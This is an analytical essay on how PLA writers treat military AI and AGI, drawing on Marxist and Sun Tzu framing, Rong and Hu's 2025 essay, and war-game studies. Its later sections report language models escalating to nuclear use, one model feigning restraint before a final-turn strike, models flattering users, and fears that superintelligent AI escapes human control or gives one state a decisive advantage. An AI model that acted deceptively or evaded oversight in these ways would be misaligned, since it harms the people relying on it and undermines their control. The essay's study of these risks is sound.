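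War games could test what is left of the original claim. Suppose a force with good officers and good software wins 80 games out of 100, but only 70 with poor officers and 45 with poor software. Software would then matter more than officers, and Mao's rule would be false for that kind of fighting. The result could easily be reversed in a long occupation, where much depends on whether villagers talk to the soldiers. The Iranian units that fought on without their leaders in 2026 are probably better recent evidence for Mao's rule than anything about algorithms.

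### Loyalty, purges and false reports

The Party also has political reasons to care who makes military decisions. In November 1938 Mao wrote that the Party must command the gun and must never let the gun command the Party. The PLA controls its officers through political education, promotion, Party committees and punishment, none of which works on a computer program. A technician could change the behaviour of a thousand drones at once by altering their software, and political officers would have no complaints from soldiers to warn them beforehand.

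Yet a leader who distrusts his officers might prefer machines, because a drone wouldn't refuse an order, join a faction or take bribes for promotions. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded the PLA's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing against demonstrators. A military court later sent him to prison.

Xi has given many signs that he distrusts his generals. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced that it was investigating Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. According to Lim, this left only two members on the commission, Xi and a career discipline inspector who had never commanded troops in the field. Lim also cites three American analysts, Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who studied thousands of PLA procurement requests. They suggested that Chinese leaders may look to AI to make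 up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

Lim found almost no support for that idea in PLA Daily, and little open discussion of the Party's interest in the matter. When contributors defend human command, they write about battlefields and commanders well over 20 times as often as they write about Party control. Lim warns against reading too much into this ratio, since an argument about professional responsibility can also protect officers from political interference. The claim that the commander decides can appeal both to officers worried about their jobs and to Party officials worried about obedience.

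Party control is therefore a plausible motive, but the evidence for it is thin, and the newspaper's position can be explained without it. The American military has no ruling party to protect, yet Pentagon policy also requires that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Many kinds of armies have reason to fear a weapon that attacks the wrong target. Politics probably matters more in limiting what PLA writers can say about the purges.

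Frightened officers provide unreliable data. Suppose a battalion has 30 amphibious vehicles, of which 18 work, but its commander reports 27 because he has seen other officers punished for bad news. If a landing requires 25 vehicles, a planning system that relies on his report will approve the operation. If the model also tends to produce the answers its user hopes for, the general will receive a false report along with AI analysis that supports it.

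The Central Military Commission knows about the false reports, and at the end of 2025 it issued disciplinary rules that condemned "fabricated training results" and pretended readiness for war. PLA Daily published 77 articles that discussed bad data for AI in 2025, up from nine in 2018. But Lim found no article, among about 57,000 on AI, command or Party control, that connected officers' fear of the purges with the data their AI would use. The newspaper's staff may not have noticed the connection, or may be unable to print it because the chairman of the Commission ordered the purges.

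Lim points out that some systems are much less exposed to the problem. Software that hunts submarines learns mainly from sonar and other sensors, and a nervous officer can't easily change what they record. Systems that advise on readiness, supplies and personnel depend on what officers write down, yet a leader who bought AI because he distrusted his officers would most want help with those subjects.

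## Marxist dialectics and Sun Tzu in writing on intelligentized war

PLA writers also draw on authorities other than Mao when they write about AI. On 24 October 2026 PLA Daily published *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (roughly, "Grasping the timing and momentum of military intelligentization"), which opens with a quotation from Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, and turns to AI in the next sentence. Engels wrote that once armies put a technical advance to use, it changes how they fight almost by force, often against their commanders' will.

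The title also echoes *The Art of War*, whose fifth chapter is about momentum (势). Tradition credits the book to the strategist Sun Tzu, who lived around 500 BC. He compares momentum to a torrent that can carry boulders. But Xi said in 2021 that timing and momentum were on China's side, so the phrase may simply come from him.

### Engels and the soldiers at St Privat

Engels developed this idea in the 1870s while working on *Anti-Dühring*, a polemic against a German philosopher. One of his examples was the battle of St Privat in August 1870, where the Prussian Guard advanced in close formation against French riflemen and, by his count, lost more than 5,000 men. After that the Prussians fought in loose lines. Soldiers had already been forming these under fire, against orders, and Engels thought they had been shrewder than their officers.

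Drone crews could change tactics in the same way. If the enemy jams their radios and their drones keep missing, crews have a strong reason to use software that finishes the attack by itself, whatever headquarters thinks about human control. Something like this has happened in Ukraine. Early in the war, operators had to guide drones all the way to the target, but some drones now steer themselves and identify targets with onboard processors, according to an AFP report in the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

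Chen Hanghui expected competition to push commanders out of individual decisions, but Engels's example suggests that the troops may do it first. This is a problem for PLA Daily's usual position that the commander must keep the final decision. If technology changes how troops fight whether or not commanders want it to, that rule may not last through a long war.

Strictly speaking, Engels's remark belongs to Marxist materialism, the view that material conditions shape how people organise and think. Dialectics is the accompanying theory that development comes from conflict between opposites.

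### Leaps

In dialectics, gradual change can turn into a sudden leap. Engels used the example of water, which warms degree by degree and then boils. Zhang Xicheng wrote in PLA Daily on 25 November 2026 that war never evolves at an even pace and that some force often pushes it suddenly into a new dimension. He identified intelligentization as that force today. The computer scientist Wang Huaimin likewise describes each new stage of war as a leap to a higher stair.

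The idea becomes useful once someone names the growing quantity and the point at which the leap occurs. For example, a simple queueing model treats the five officers who can review 150 drone sightings an hour as one fast reviewer, with sightings arriving at random. If *a* sightings arrive per hour on average, the average time to an answer, in hours, is 1 ÷ (150 − *a*).

| Sightings an hour | Average time to an answer |
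|---|---|
| 100 | about 1 minute |
| 140 | 6 minutes |
| 149 | 1 hour |
| 150 or more | grows without limit |

Increasing sightings from 100 to 140 an hour adds about five minutes to each answer. At 150, the staff can no longer keep up. This change from delay to overload is a real leap, and knowing where it happens would help a planner decide when to add officers or software.

Zhang Xicheng uses the leap to make his appeal urgent, but he doesn't name a threshold. He compares preparing for intelligentized war to a quiz question that goes to whoever answers first, and warns that a force that is slightly late will find it hard to overtake its rivals. Yet Liu Guozhi had used a similar picture of disruptive change to argue that a latecomer could overtake, so a belief in leaps can support either conclusion.

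Zhang's practical advice would be sound even if war changed slowly rather than in leaps. He complains that some units receive new equipment but still plan by old habits, and that smart weapons without shared data are only "technological ornaments". He also wants the military to take new technology out of the laboratory and test it against an opponent in training.

### Spear and shield

The Chinese word for "contradiction" (矛盾) literally means "spear and shield". It comes from an ancient story about a merchant who claimed that his spear could pierce anything and that nothing could pierce his shield. Mao used the word for the conflict of opposites that he thought drove all change.

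In early 2026 Pei Shuai and Shi Haiming of the National Defense University predicted a spear-and-shield spiral between drones and the defences against them. Their examples of spears included a Swedish exercise in which one soldier controlled a hundred drones. Their shields included lasers, microwaves and Merops, an American system that uses AI to recognise drones and lock on to them.

The belief that every strength creates its opposite prompts planners to look for countermeasures. For example, a drone that chooses its own targets doesn't need a radio link, so jamming won't stop it, but it relies on its camera, which makes decoys more useful. Planners still have to find that weakness by studying the machine. They can't learn from the idea of a "spiral" which side is ahead or how long its lead will last, and they need to know both before choosing between drones and lasers.

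Sometimes the idea only introduces an argument that doesn't depend on it. The contributor to PLA Daily who warned in May 2020 about fading human supervision began by writing that advanced technology brings great danger whenever it extends human abilities. But to explain why countries would race ahead anyway, he relied on the prisoner's dilemma, which American mathematicians devised in 1950.

### Winning mechanisms

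PLA theorists use the term "winning mechanisms" (制胜机理) for what causes victory in a particular kind of war. In mechanized war, the mechanism might be massing more firepower than the enemy, and in intelligentized war it might be deciding sooner. Marxist thought supports the search for such mechanisms. Mao wrote in 1936 that anyone directing a war must study the laws of war, and that these laws change as war develops.

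On 1 October 2019, the 70th anniversary of the People's Republic, PLA Daily (2019) printed short statements by military researchers. Zhang Zhanqi promised to study the winning mechanisms of modern war. Wu Yongliang wrote that first-rate armies design wars, second-rate armies cope with them and third-rate armies trail behind them. Cai Changhai said that strategic researchers must not tell lies.

The vocabulary has since become formulaic. In August 2026 a contributor to PLA Daily looked for new mechanisms in military training, and that November another wrote that AI was reshaping the inner mechanisms of war. China Military Online has used the headline "Grasp the laws of building military AI agents".

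Writers who set out to grasp the laws of intelligentized war assume that such laws exist. This gives them a reason to write "inevitably" where the evidence supports only "perhaps", because a claim that often fails is hardly a law. Zhang Xicheng, for instance, writes that AI will inevitably reshape the logic of victory. In 2020 the Taiwanese analyst Hsieh judged that the PLA was still observing, exploring and experimenting in its search for these laws.

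The shrinking OODA loop is a trend that can be mistaken for a law. A PLA Daily contributor compared the loop's length in five wars and concluded in May 2021 that war was entering an age of kills within seconds. By his figures, the cycle fell from three days in 1991 to ten minutes in 2003, so it halved about every 16 months. If that were a law, a cycle would have taken a tenth of a second in 2020 and would take about five milliseconds in 2026, which is too short for any drone to turn towards a target. The contributor also warned that the course of battles was becoming harder to predict, and this applies to his own forecast too.

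Engels made a worse mistake in *Anti-Dühring* when he declared that guns and rifles had become so good that no further progress could revolutionise war on land. Machine guns, tanks and military aircraft followed within forty years.

Even writers who recommend caution can fall into the habit. Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng want commanders to think in probabilities, including about the enemy's plans, yet in their introduction they promise to study the "inner laws" of how AI changes military thinking. They also claim that the number of variables on the battlefield will grow exponentially, without saying how likely this is.

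The search for mechanisms is more useful when it leads to tests. In the 2019 anniversary issue, Yao Jian, who had trained as an engineer, wanted military theorists to combine new concepts with operational experiments. A war game could test the rule that the faster side wins. Suppose a force that decides in two minutes beats one that takes ten minutes in 80 games out of 100, but in only 45 when the faster force has poor information. Speed would then be a winning mechanism only for a force with good information.

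### Sun Tzu on when to fight

A contributor to PLA Daily applied Sun Tzu to drones in July 2021. He quoted the line that whoever knows when he can fight and when he can't will win, and concluded that commanders must understand the inner mechanisms of drone and counter-drone warfare to avoid the enemy's strengths and strike his weaknesses. He compared drone forces, which attack troops, vital targets and the links in an enemy's system, with counter-drone forces, which protect against reconnaissance, jamming and strikes.

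The comparison is sensible, but Sun Tzu's line is about whether to fight at all, and deciding that takes numbers, not just a list of what each force does. Suppose an air-defence battery has 60 missiles, each with a two-in-three chance of hitting, and 90 drones are coming. If it fires everything, it will destroy about 40 drones and 50 will get through. Unless it is protecting something worth more than itself, it should switch off its radar and hide. Against 30 drones, it would need about 45 missiles, so it could fight.

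The line about knowing when to fight comes from a list of five signs of victory. Another is an able general whose ruler doesn't interfere with him. This sign is harder to apply in a Party army, especially one whose senior officers like to direct small units themselves. AI could make interference easier by showing a leader in Beijing what every company is doing.

### Foreknowledge, deception and winning without fighting

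The July 2021 contributor put his quotation under a heading about "temple calculation" (庙算). In Sun Tzu's first chapter, a ruler's advisers compare the two sides before a war, and the side with more points in its favour should win. The character for "calculation" (算) also begins the modern word for "algorithm" (算法), so readers may too easily see Sun Tzu as anticipating military software.

In the last chapter of *The Art of War*, however, Sun Tzu writes that foreknowledge can't come from spirits, analogy with past events or calculation (some translators think the last item means reading the heavens). It has to come from people who know the enemy's situation, and he goes on to describe five kinds of spy. Zhang and Meng want software to draw lessons from a database of past wars and exercises, which is close to the analogy he rejects. An officer could therefore quote the book against their proposal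 as well as for it.

Sun Tzu also called war a way of deception and advised provoking an angry enemy. A contributor to PLA Daily (2020) gave an example from 203 BC. Cao Jiu had orders to stay inside the city of Chenggao and defend it. Enemy soldiers insulted him under the walls and waved banners that showed livestock and bore his name, until he attacked in anger and lost his army. Software can't be angered, but an enemy who understands how it makes decisions can still deceive it. If a program orders an attack whenever it is 90 per cent sure of a valuable target, an enemy who learns that threshold can build a decoy that meets it.

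One English version translates Li Minghai's phrase about algorithms as "winning without fighting," which is probably Sun Tzu's most famous idea. Li's original wording is closer to a different passage in Sun Tzu, in which a victorious army first secures victory and then goes to battle.

AI is poorly suited to winning without fighting because the enemy has to believe in a strength he can't see. Suppose a defender values his independence at 100 points and expects a war to do 40 points of damage. If he thinks he has a 60 per cent chance of winning, fighting is worth 20 points to him, so he fights. If the attacker demonstrates its software and the defender lowers his estimate to 30 per cent, fighting is worth minus 10, so he gives in. But a demonstration also helps him design decoys. If these bring his chances back to 50 per cent, he fights, and the attacker has revealed some of its secrets. A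 parade of missiles carries less of this risk, because seeing a missile doesn't make it much easier to stop.

### A distinct theory or a required idiom?

Kania argued in 2021 that the PLA would probably use new technology differently from the American military, partly because the PLA has a distinct strategic culture. On this view, officers who study dialectics and Sun Tzu learn to look for contradictions, indirect attacks and laws of war, and their plans for AI reflect that training.

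The opposing view is that Chinese analysts are obliged to use Marx and Sun Tzu to present ideas that Americans also hold. Jia and Wang rely on Boyd's loop instead, which shows how much a Chinese analyst can do without Marx or Sun Tzu. In the United States, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, call AI systems "epistemic actors" that choose which data matter and offer commanders options. They also think AI compresses the cycle of sensing, analysis and response, according to Small Wars Journal's summary. Zhang and Meng would agree with most of these claims.

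Military leaders outside the Marxist tradition also make confident forecasts. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer in charge of modernising NATO's forces, told reporters in Brussels that the alliance would lose the war if it slowed down on AI, and that this was "100 per cent" certain.

"Compulsory" is too strong, though, because PLA Daily printed Zhang Xicheng's article, which doesn't mention Marx, Engels, Mao or Sun Tzu. The contributor who told the story of Cao Jiu cited both Clausewitz, a Prussian general, and an ancient Chinese history to make the same point about anger. The two traditions are so easy to swap that neither contributes much to the reasoning.

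The ideas have also crossed borders too often to belong to one country. The Academy of Military Science's account of war as a contest of materials, energy and information, which Iida describes, recalls the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1948 that "information is information, not matter or energy", and that no materialism could survive without admitting it. In the other direction, American strategists developed their idea of a "revolution in military affairs" partly from openly Marxist Soviet writing of Marshal Ogarkov's time. Americans still argue about whether such revolutions are real, as in the War on the Rocks podcast episode *What's a Revolution in Military Affairs Good For?*, and PLA authors have the same argument about intelligentized war.

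Chinese writing differs most clearly in how it treats politics. In *China shifting military forces to advanced drone warfare*, Bill Gertz describes a 2025 PLA study by Colonel Zhao Hui and Major Zhang Yicheng on how unmanned war affects political work. They want drone warfare to follow the "fundamental principles of Marxist war theory" and troops to put self-sacrifice before self-preservation. Mao had treated self-sacrifice and self-preservation as opposites that depend on each other, because some soldiers risk death so that the rest can survive.

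This use of Marxism affects how political officers have to train soldiers. It also fits oddly with drones, whose main attraction is that they keep soldiers out of danger. Drone crews are valuable targets and some will need courage, but a crew that can move out of range and keep flying has no military reason to sacrifice itself.

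## The PLA Daily article on AGI of January 2025

On 21 January 2025, PLA Daily published "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI", a full-page essay by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng on how AGI would change war. It is one of the few known PLA texts about AGI itself. Rong and Hu cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Plato, but not Engels or Sun Tzu.

Both men belong to the National Defense University's College of Joint Operations. Hu, a professor who held the rank of major general, was chief designer of the PLA's first large computer war-gaming system. That experience is relevant to the essay, which mentions war games twice. Xi Jinping signed the order for one of Hu's decorations, and by 2020 students had played Hu's audio course on the science of war more than 33 million times.

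The essay ran on page 7, in "Military Forum", as part of the newspaper's column on intelligentized warfare. The translator produced the full English version in 2026 with AI help, then edited it against the Chinese text and added notes on the difficult phrases.

### Does AGI merely enable?

Rong and Hu begin by writing that many people think large AI models only make existing weapons smarter, a view the article rejects. On this view, AI resembles cyberweapons, which raised great hopes when they first appeared but now look overrated. The article's word for improving weapons in this way is 赋能 ("enabling"), which Chinese economic policy often uses for technology that improves existing industries.

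The article says that AGI would react faster than people, know far more and, "more importantly", speed up science and technology. An AGI that helps develop new alloys, engines and sensors could improve every weapon that follows, while one that helps fly a fighter improves just that fighter. This idea is much closer to Vinge and Kurzweil's singularity than to Chen Hanghui's.

This is probably the essay's most important claim, but Rong and Hu make it in a single sentence. They don't say how large the effect would be or how quickly it would reach the battlefield. Suppose a new missile takes ten years, four for design and six for building and testing. If AGI makes the design work ten times faster, the programme still takes 6.4 years, because engineers still need six years to build and test the missile. But an army could run many copies of the AGI on different designs, so it might get far more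 new weapons even if each one took years.

They also argue that "enabling" hardly covers what AI already does, listing autonomous weapons, intelligence analysis, decision-making, training and logistics. But apart from autonomous weapons, these are jobs that officers have always done and that software now helps them do, which is what the sceptics mean by "enabling".

### Would AGI end war?

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars come from mistaken estimates of each side's strength or will. Rong and Hu report that some scholars expect AGI to make war rarer by correcting these mistakes.

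For example, two governments might dispute territory worth 100 points to each. Each would lose 20 points by going to war, whoever won. One government thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, so it expects 60 points from fighting. The other puts its own chance at 65 per cent and expects 45. Together they want 105 points, so no division of the territory can satisfy both. If better intelligence persuades the first government that its chance is only 70 per cent, the two want 95 points between them and can make a deal.

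Rong and Hu accept that AGI could prevent many such errors, but they don't expect it to bring peace, because some wars have other causes. AGI is also unpredictable and opaque, and nobody has used it in war, so they expect it to add an "artificial intelligence fog". Accurate predictions could also make leaders overconfident and tempt them into desperate gambles. In the example, a forecast that pushed the first government's estimate back up to 80 per cent would destroy the deal.

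Their next claim is the most alarming one in the essay. AGI gives the attacker such an advantage, they write, that the best defence becomes striking first. Whether this follows depends on how large the advantage is. Suppose a state values peace at 70 points, victory at 100 and defeat at nothing. Whoever attacks first wins with probability *f*, and the state thinks its rival will attack with probability *p*. Attacking first pays when

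100*f* > 70(1 − *p*) + 100(1 − *f*)*p*

| Attacker's chance of winning | When attacking first pays |
|---|---|
| 50% | Never |
| 60% | If the rival is more than one-third likely to attack |
| 70% | On any suspicion at all |

A modest advantage is dangerous only between states that already fear each other, but a large one could turn any suspicion into a war. Nuclear weapons reduce the incentive to attack. If retaliation would cut the value of victory to 10 points, even an attacker with a 70 per cent chance of winning should wait unless it is about 94 per cent sure that an attack is coming.

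Rong and Hu don't show that AGI would favour attackers. They mention speed and swarms, but a defender can have both. The PLA Daily contributor of May 2020 had a sounder reason to fear first strikes, which was that the time to react is shrinking. That reason holds even if attack isn't generally stronger than defence. He added that a misjudgment by automated strategic systems would be devastating.

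The essay also warns that AGI will spread more easily than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and that countries may field immature versions because they are behind. Its evidence is that small and medium-sized states have been buying drones in large numbers. This is weak evidence about AGI, since a country can buy a drone without being able to train a leading model. The drone example becomes more relevant if somebody steals a trained model or gives one away.

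### Would AGI be the ultimate deterrent?

Rong and Hu use "ultimate deterrent" to mean a weapon so powerful that nobody can use it, as with nuclear weapons under mutually assured destruction. AGI might qualify because it is fast, acts decisively and feels no empathy. But they see a dilemma over who gives the order to fire. Giving AGI that authority means machines decide who lives and dies, but if people keep it, an enemy may hope they will hesitate, which makes the threat much less effective.

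Some research supports the first half of the dilemma. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems could be more credible because people had less control over them. If retaliation is automated, a leader who loses his nerve may not be able to stop it.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weak because an enemy can't see an AGI's strength as he can see a hydrogen bomb's. Rong and Hu concede that this makes it easy to overestimate an adversary. Overestimation may deter a state from attacking, but fear may also drive that state into an arms race or a first strike. They leave open whether AGI would be the ultimate deterrent.

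The article then asks whether people could control an AGI that had surpassed them. It cites Hinton, who said he had never seen something more intelligent controlled by something less intelligent, and research teams who doubt that people could supervise superintelligent AI. This doubt is unusual for PLA Daily, which regularly publishes assurances that the commander will keep the final decision. If the teams are right, leaving that decision to the commander would give people little control, because the AGI could shape everything he knew beforehand.

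Hinton's observation is suggestive but proves little. He has named an exception, the baby who gets its mother to do what it wants. Generals also command colonels who are cleverer than they are, though the difference is small and a colonel can't copy himself. Nobody has yet built a machine that is clearly superhuman in every domain, so past cases can't settle whether people could control one. Rong and Hu offer no method for controlling one.

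### The experiment with eight nations

The essay's only experimental evidence is a war-gaming study in which, according to Rong and Hu, large models "suddenly launched nuclear attacks" even in a neutral posture. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is the study in question. Rong and Hu credit it to Cornell University, but the researchers worked at Georgia Tech, Stanford, Northeastern and a war-gaming centre at the Hoover Institution. Cornell only hosts arXiv, where the first version appeared. Press reports made the same mistake, and Rong and Hu may well have taken it from one of them.

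In each simulation, eight copies of one language model governed eight invented countries named after colours. Every country had a short history and a set of goals loosely based on a real state. On each of 14 simulated days, each copy wrote down its private reasoning and then chose up to three actions from a list of 27, which ran from disarmament and trade deals to a full nuclear attack. A separate model then described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 simulations. They didn't tell the models that the world was simulated.

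They measured escalation by scoring each action for severity. Peaceful steps scored −2, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and nuclear attack 60. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 at the start to 26 at the end. No model showed a statistically significant move towards peace in any scenario.

Nuclear attacks were rarer than the essay suggests. These are the results for the neutral scenario:

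| Model | Nuclear share of all actions | Average number per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0% | 0 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 0.20% | 0.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.21% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.08% | 20.4 |

GPT-4-Base had not been trained, as chatbots are, to follow instructions and avoid harm. It once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched no nuclear attacks in any of the three scenarios.

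The "neutral" scenario was also less neutral than Rong and Hu's wording implies. No invasion or cyberattack had yet taken place, but the countries still had their goals, and some wanted to change the existing order at others' expense. Rivera and colleagues called their work an illustrative proof of concept and warned that the prompts probably affected the results.

Still, even rare nuclear attacks are a good reason to keep such models out of launch decisions. But the experiment provides little evidence about AGI. The models were 2023 chatbots, far less capable than people at most work, and they followed the instructions in their prompts. A machine that escalates because it misjudges a crisis poses a different problem from one that outwits the people supervising it. The essay discusses both problems without distinguishing them.

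### What newer tests found

Two 2026 studies tested much stronger models. Payne, a strategist at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

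Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which a random accident built into the game escalated to all-out nuclear war. No model made a concession, however badly it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position.

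GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one game it built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear campaign on the last turn. An officer who had tested it only in open-ended crises would have badly misjudged it. The percentages rest on few cases, though. Each model played 14 sides in total, including those in its game against itself, so Gemini's 7 per cent for all-out war represents a single game.

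A benchmark from August 2026 had less alarming results. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight American and Chinese models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers. On the questions about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, but the models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers.

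GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Part of the difference comes from counting, because Payne counts games and the benchmark counts single answers. His games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model chose nuclear use 2 per cent of the time in each turn, independently, it would do so at least once in

1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28%

of games. That is still well below 64 per cent, so the setting must matter as well. An adviser answering one question has no rival who keeps gaining ground and no deadline coming closer. Every game Payne ran also ended with a winner, so a concession may have looked to the models like the first step to losing.

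The benchmark also raises a worry about inconsistency. The researchers asked each question five times, with the options in a new order each time. On escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of prompts, and DeepSeek moved between nuclear and non-nuclear options on 42 per cent of them. A staff that consulted such a model only once could mistake a chance answer for one it gives consistently.

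Chinese models varied at least as much as American ones. Baidu's ERNIE chose nuclear threats or nuclear use least often, and Zhipu's GLM chose them most often. Models chose these options in 10 per cent of answers when advising the United States and 31 per cent when advising North Korea. In a sample of answers that Jensen and colleagues read closely, a quarter of those written for China invoked its no-first-use nuclear policy. Models may therefore repeat a state's declared doctrine in a crisis even when its leaders would depart from it.

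These results support Rong and Hu's reluctance to hand over the authority to fire. Stronger models have not become reliably cautious, and their behaviour depends heavily on how people set up the task.

### Would AGI change the nature of war?

Rong and Hu expand their fourth question into several others. They ask whether fighting done entirely by machines would still be "violent and bloody warfare," whether a war could end in a simulation before it begins, and whether small and weak nations will have any chance.

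His question about simulation is interesting because he designs war games, but he and Rong don't answer it. Both governments would have to trust the same program, and each would want to hide forces from it. A state with a secret way of blinding enemy satellites could win the war even after losing the simulation.

The article spends longer on language. Following Harari, it argues that people act through language, so a machine that masters it could overturn civilisation without being conscious. Such a machine could build intimate relationships with people, forge battlefield reports and weaken the will to fight. The article also raises the possibility that people might come to worship AGI as a new deity. By its account, Harari argues that computers don't need killer robots if they can get people to pull the trigger. An army that watches only its autonomous weapons might miss this danger, because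 a person would still approve every shot.

The PLA Daily article argues that war's form may change but its essence won't. War will still force an enemy to submit, and its core is "human nature" (人性), which the article defines broadly as the product of culture, history, behaviour and values. The article argues that AI can hardly copy this fully, so people can't hand ethical and political decisions over to it. It also calls for AI to be "aligned" with human values, the term AI safety researchers also use.

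The argument depends mostly on how the article defines war. If war is by definition a human activity, no machine can change its nature, whatever happens on the battlefield. The article also says AI must remain under human control because somebody might misuse it in a moment of passion. But passion is a human failing, so this could just as well be a reason to restrict the commander. It makes more sense as a reason to require several people to agree before anyone can use the system.

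### Would AGI overturn the theory of war?

Some people have fed military classics, philosophy and economics into language models and obtained interpretations that were "not without originality". Rong and Hu accept that this might improve the theory of war a little, but argue that it could not replace the theorist, because the science of war is practical as well as theoretical.

In the English version, AGI is "fundamentally incapable of grasping" the practical side. The Chinese (根本做不到) is closer to "simply can't do it", so the claim is about practice more than understanding. Either version fits badly with the start of the essay, because chemistry and engineering are practical too, and if AGI can't cope with practice, it is hard to see how it would speed up science so much. Most PLA officers know war only from books, exercises and simulations like Hu's, and a machine as intelligent as they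 are could use all of these.

### An adversary's AGI surprise strike

Rong and Hu conclude that AGI will disrupt the concept of war far more than mechanization or informatization did. They want the military to embrace AGI boldly but cautiously, and to strengthen oversight. They say the most urgent tasks are learning to cooperate with AGI and guarding against an adversary's AGI surprise strike.

The translator takes 突袭 here to mean a deliberate attack that uses AGI, not a technological surprise. The word normally means a sudden attack, but it is also the second half of 技术突袭 ("technological surprise attack"), the old PLA fear of an unexpected American weapon. Rong and Hu could also mean that a rival suddenly reveals an AGI that nobody knew it had. The PLA would want dispersed forces and good warning systems against an attack, but spies and scientists watching foreign laboratories against a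 hidden breakthrough.

The essay gives no date for any of this. In an afterword, the editor Ye Chaoyang writes that whenever people believe they have come 90 per cent of the way to general AI, they look back and find they may have come barely 10 per cent.

### Did anything follow?

The translator concludes that PLA writers did not visibly follow up on the essay's treatment of AGI as a transformative and possibly uncontrollable technology, and turned instead to practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek had released R1, the model that made it famous, the day before Rong and Hu's essay appeared.

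The translator dates the first brief notice of the essay by foreign analysts to March 2025, but the Center for China Analysis' *PLA Watch #1* (2025), a newsletter for January, already had "PLA views on AGI and deterrence" in its headline. This very probably refers to Rong and Hu's essay.

The worry about losing control appeared both before and after the January 2025 article. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) surveyed some 370 theory articles that PLA Daily had printed in 2023. The risks listed in those articles already included loss of human control and unintended escalation. When Jiang Bin called for human primacy in March 2026, he also objected to algorithms holding power over life and death, much as Rong and Hu had.

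The best test of the translator's claim is a PLA Daily article of 19 August 2026 on military AI agents. Kong Rui, Chen Xiaoqian and Sun Penghao describe agents that identify targets, assess a situation and plan actions by themselves, work together in networks, and keep improving their algorithms in combat. They say the speed of human thought limited the pace of traditional operations, and that agents will remove this limit. More autonomous agents are less predictable, and they warn that an agent out of control could set off a catastrophic chain reaction.

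This clearly follows up on one part of the essay. The three authors also raise two dangers that Rong and Hu neglect. There may be nobody responsible for an agent's decision to kill, and officers who rely on agents may lose their own skills, so that an army's strength collapses when the system fails. But the three never mention AGI or superintelligence, or discuss deterrence or a first strike. They consider agents dangerous because agents make mistakes in confusing conditions.

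The view that Rong and Hu attacked still appeared in other writing. Sun Bailin, an adviser to the Chinese Association of Automation, begins the abstract of a 2026 article on military AI by saying that AI "enables" every industry, using the same word, 赋能. He then discusses weapons and combat effectiveness without mentioning AGI.

The translator's claim therefore holds for AGI, at least in these texts, but fails for loss of control. The difference affects which remedies would work. Kong, Chen and Sun want several layers of safety valves, emergency procedures and a human in the loop, and they think that giving up agents out of fear would be worse than ignoring the risks. Safety valves make sense for a drone swarm that mistakes a fishing fleet for a landing force, but they are much weaker against Hinton's problem, because a machine more intelligent than its designers might find a way around them.

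## Chinese answers to the claim that AGI would decide the balance of power

Rong and Hu worried that an adversary might use AGI against China first. Some Western authors make the larger claim that the first country to build AGI could become too strong for any rival to resist. Few Chinese texts answer this claim as a whole, but many accept or reject parts of it.

### From a small lead to a decisive one

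The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea of a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014). A project or country has one if its technology and other strengths would let it achieve "complete world domination", even if it chooses not to. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it did not try to conquer the Soviet Union, though its few bombs might not have been enough to do so.

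The argument starts with self-improvement, the usual mechanism behind a technological singularity. Engineers could run thousands of copies of an AI and set them to work on its successor. Bostrom describes the speed of progress as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount and quality of the work that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the next improvement. Once the AI does most of the work, each improvement increases optimization power, so progress speeds up unless recalcitrance grows just as fast.

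If AI takes over AI research, a small lead could become a huge one. For example, two countries might have AI that doubles in ability every seven months, with one country seven months ahead. If the leader's AI then takes over the research and starts doubling in ability every month, it will double seven times in the seven months the rival needs to reach the same point, making it 128 times as capable as the rival's. But if slow experiments and scarce chips hold the leader to one doubling every three and a half months, its AI will be only four times as capable. Bostrom likewise thought that one project would probably end up dominant if the change took days, but not if it took decades.

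Finally, the leader has to turn its AI's ability into military power before the others catch up. The AI might design new weapons, break into enemy networks or find hidden nuclear missiles. This is probably the weakest step, because an AI that is 128 times better at research doesn't increase its owner's missile stock by the same factor.

### Racing and sabotage

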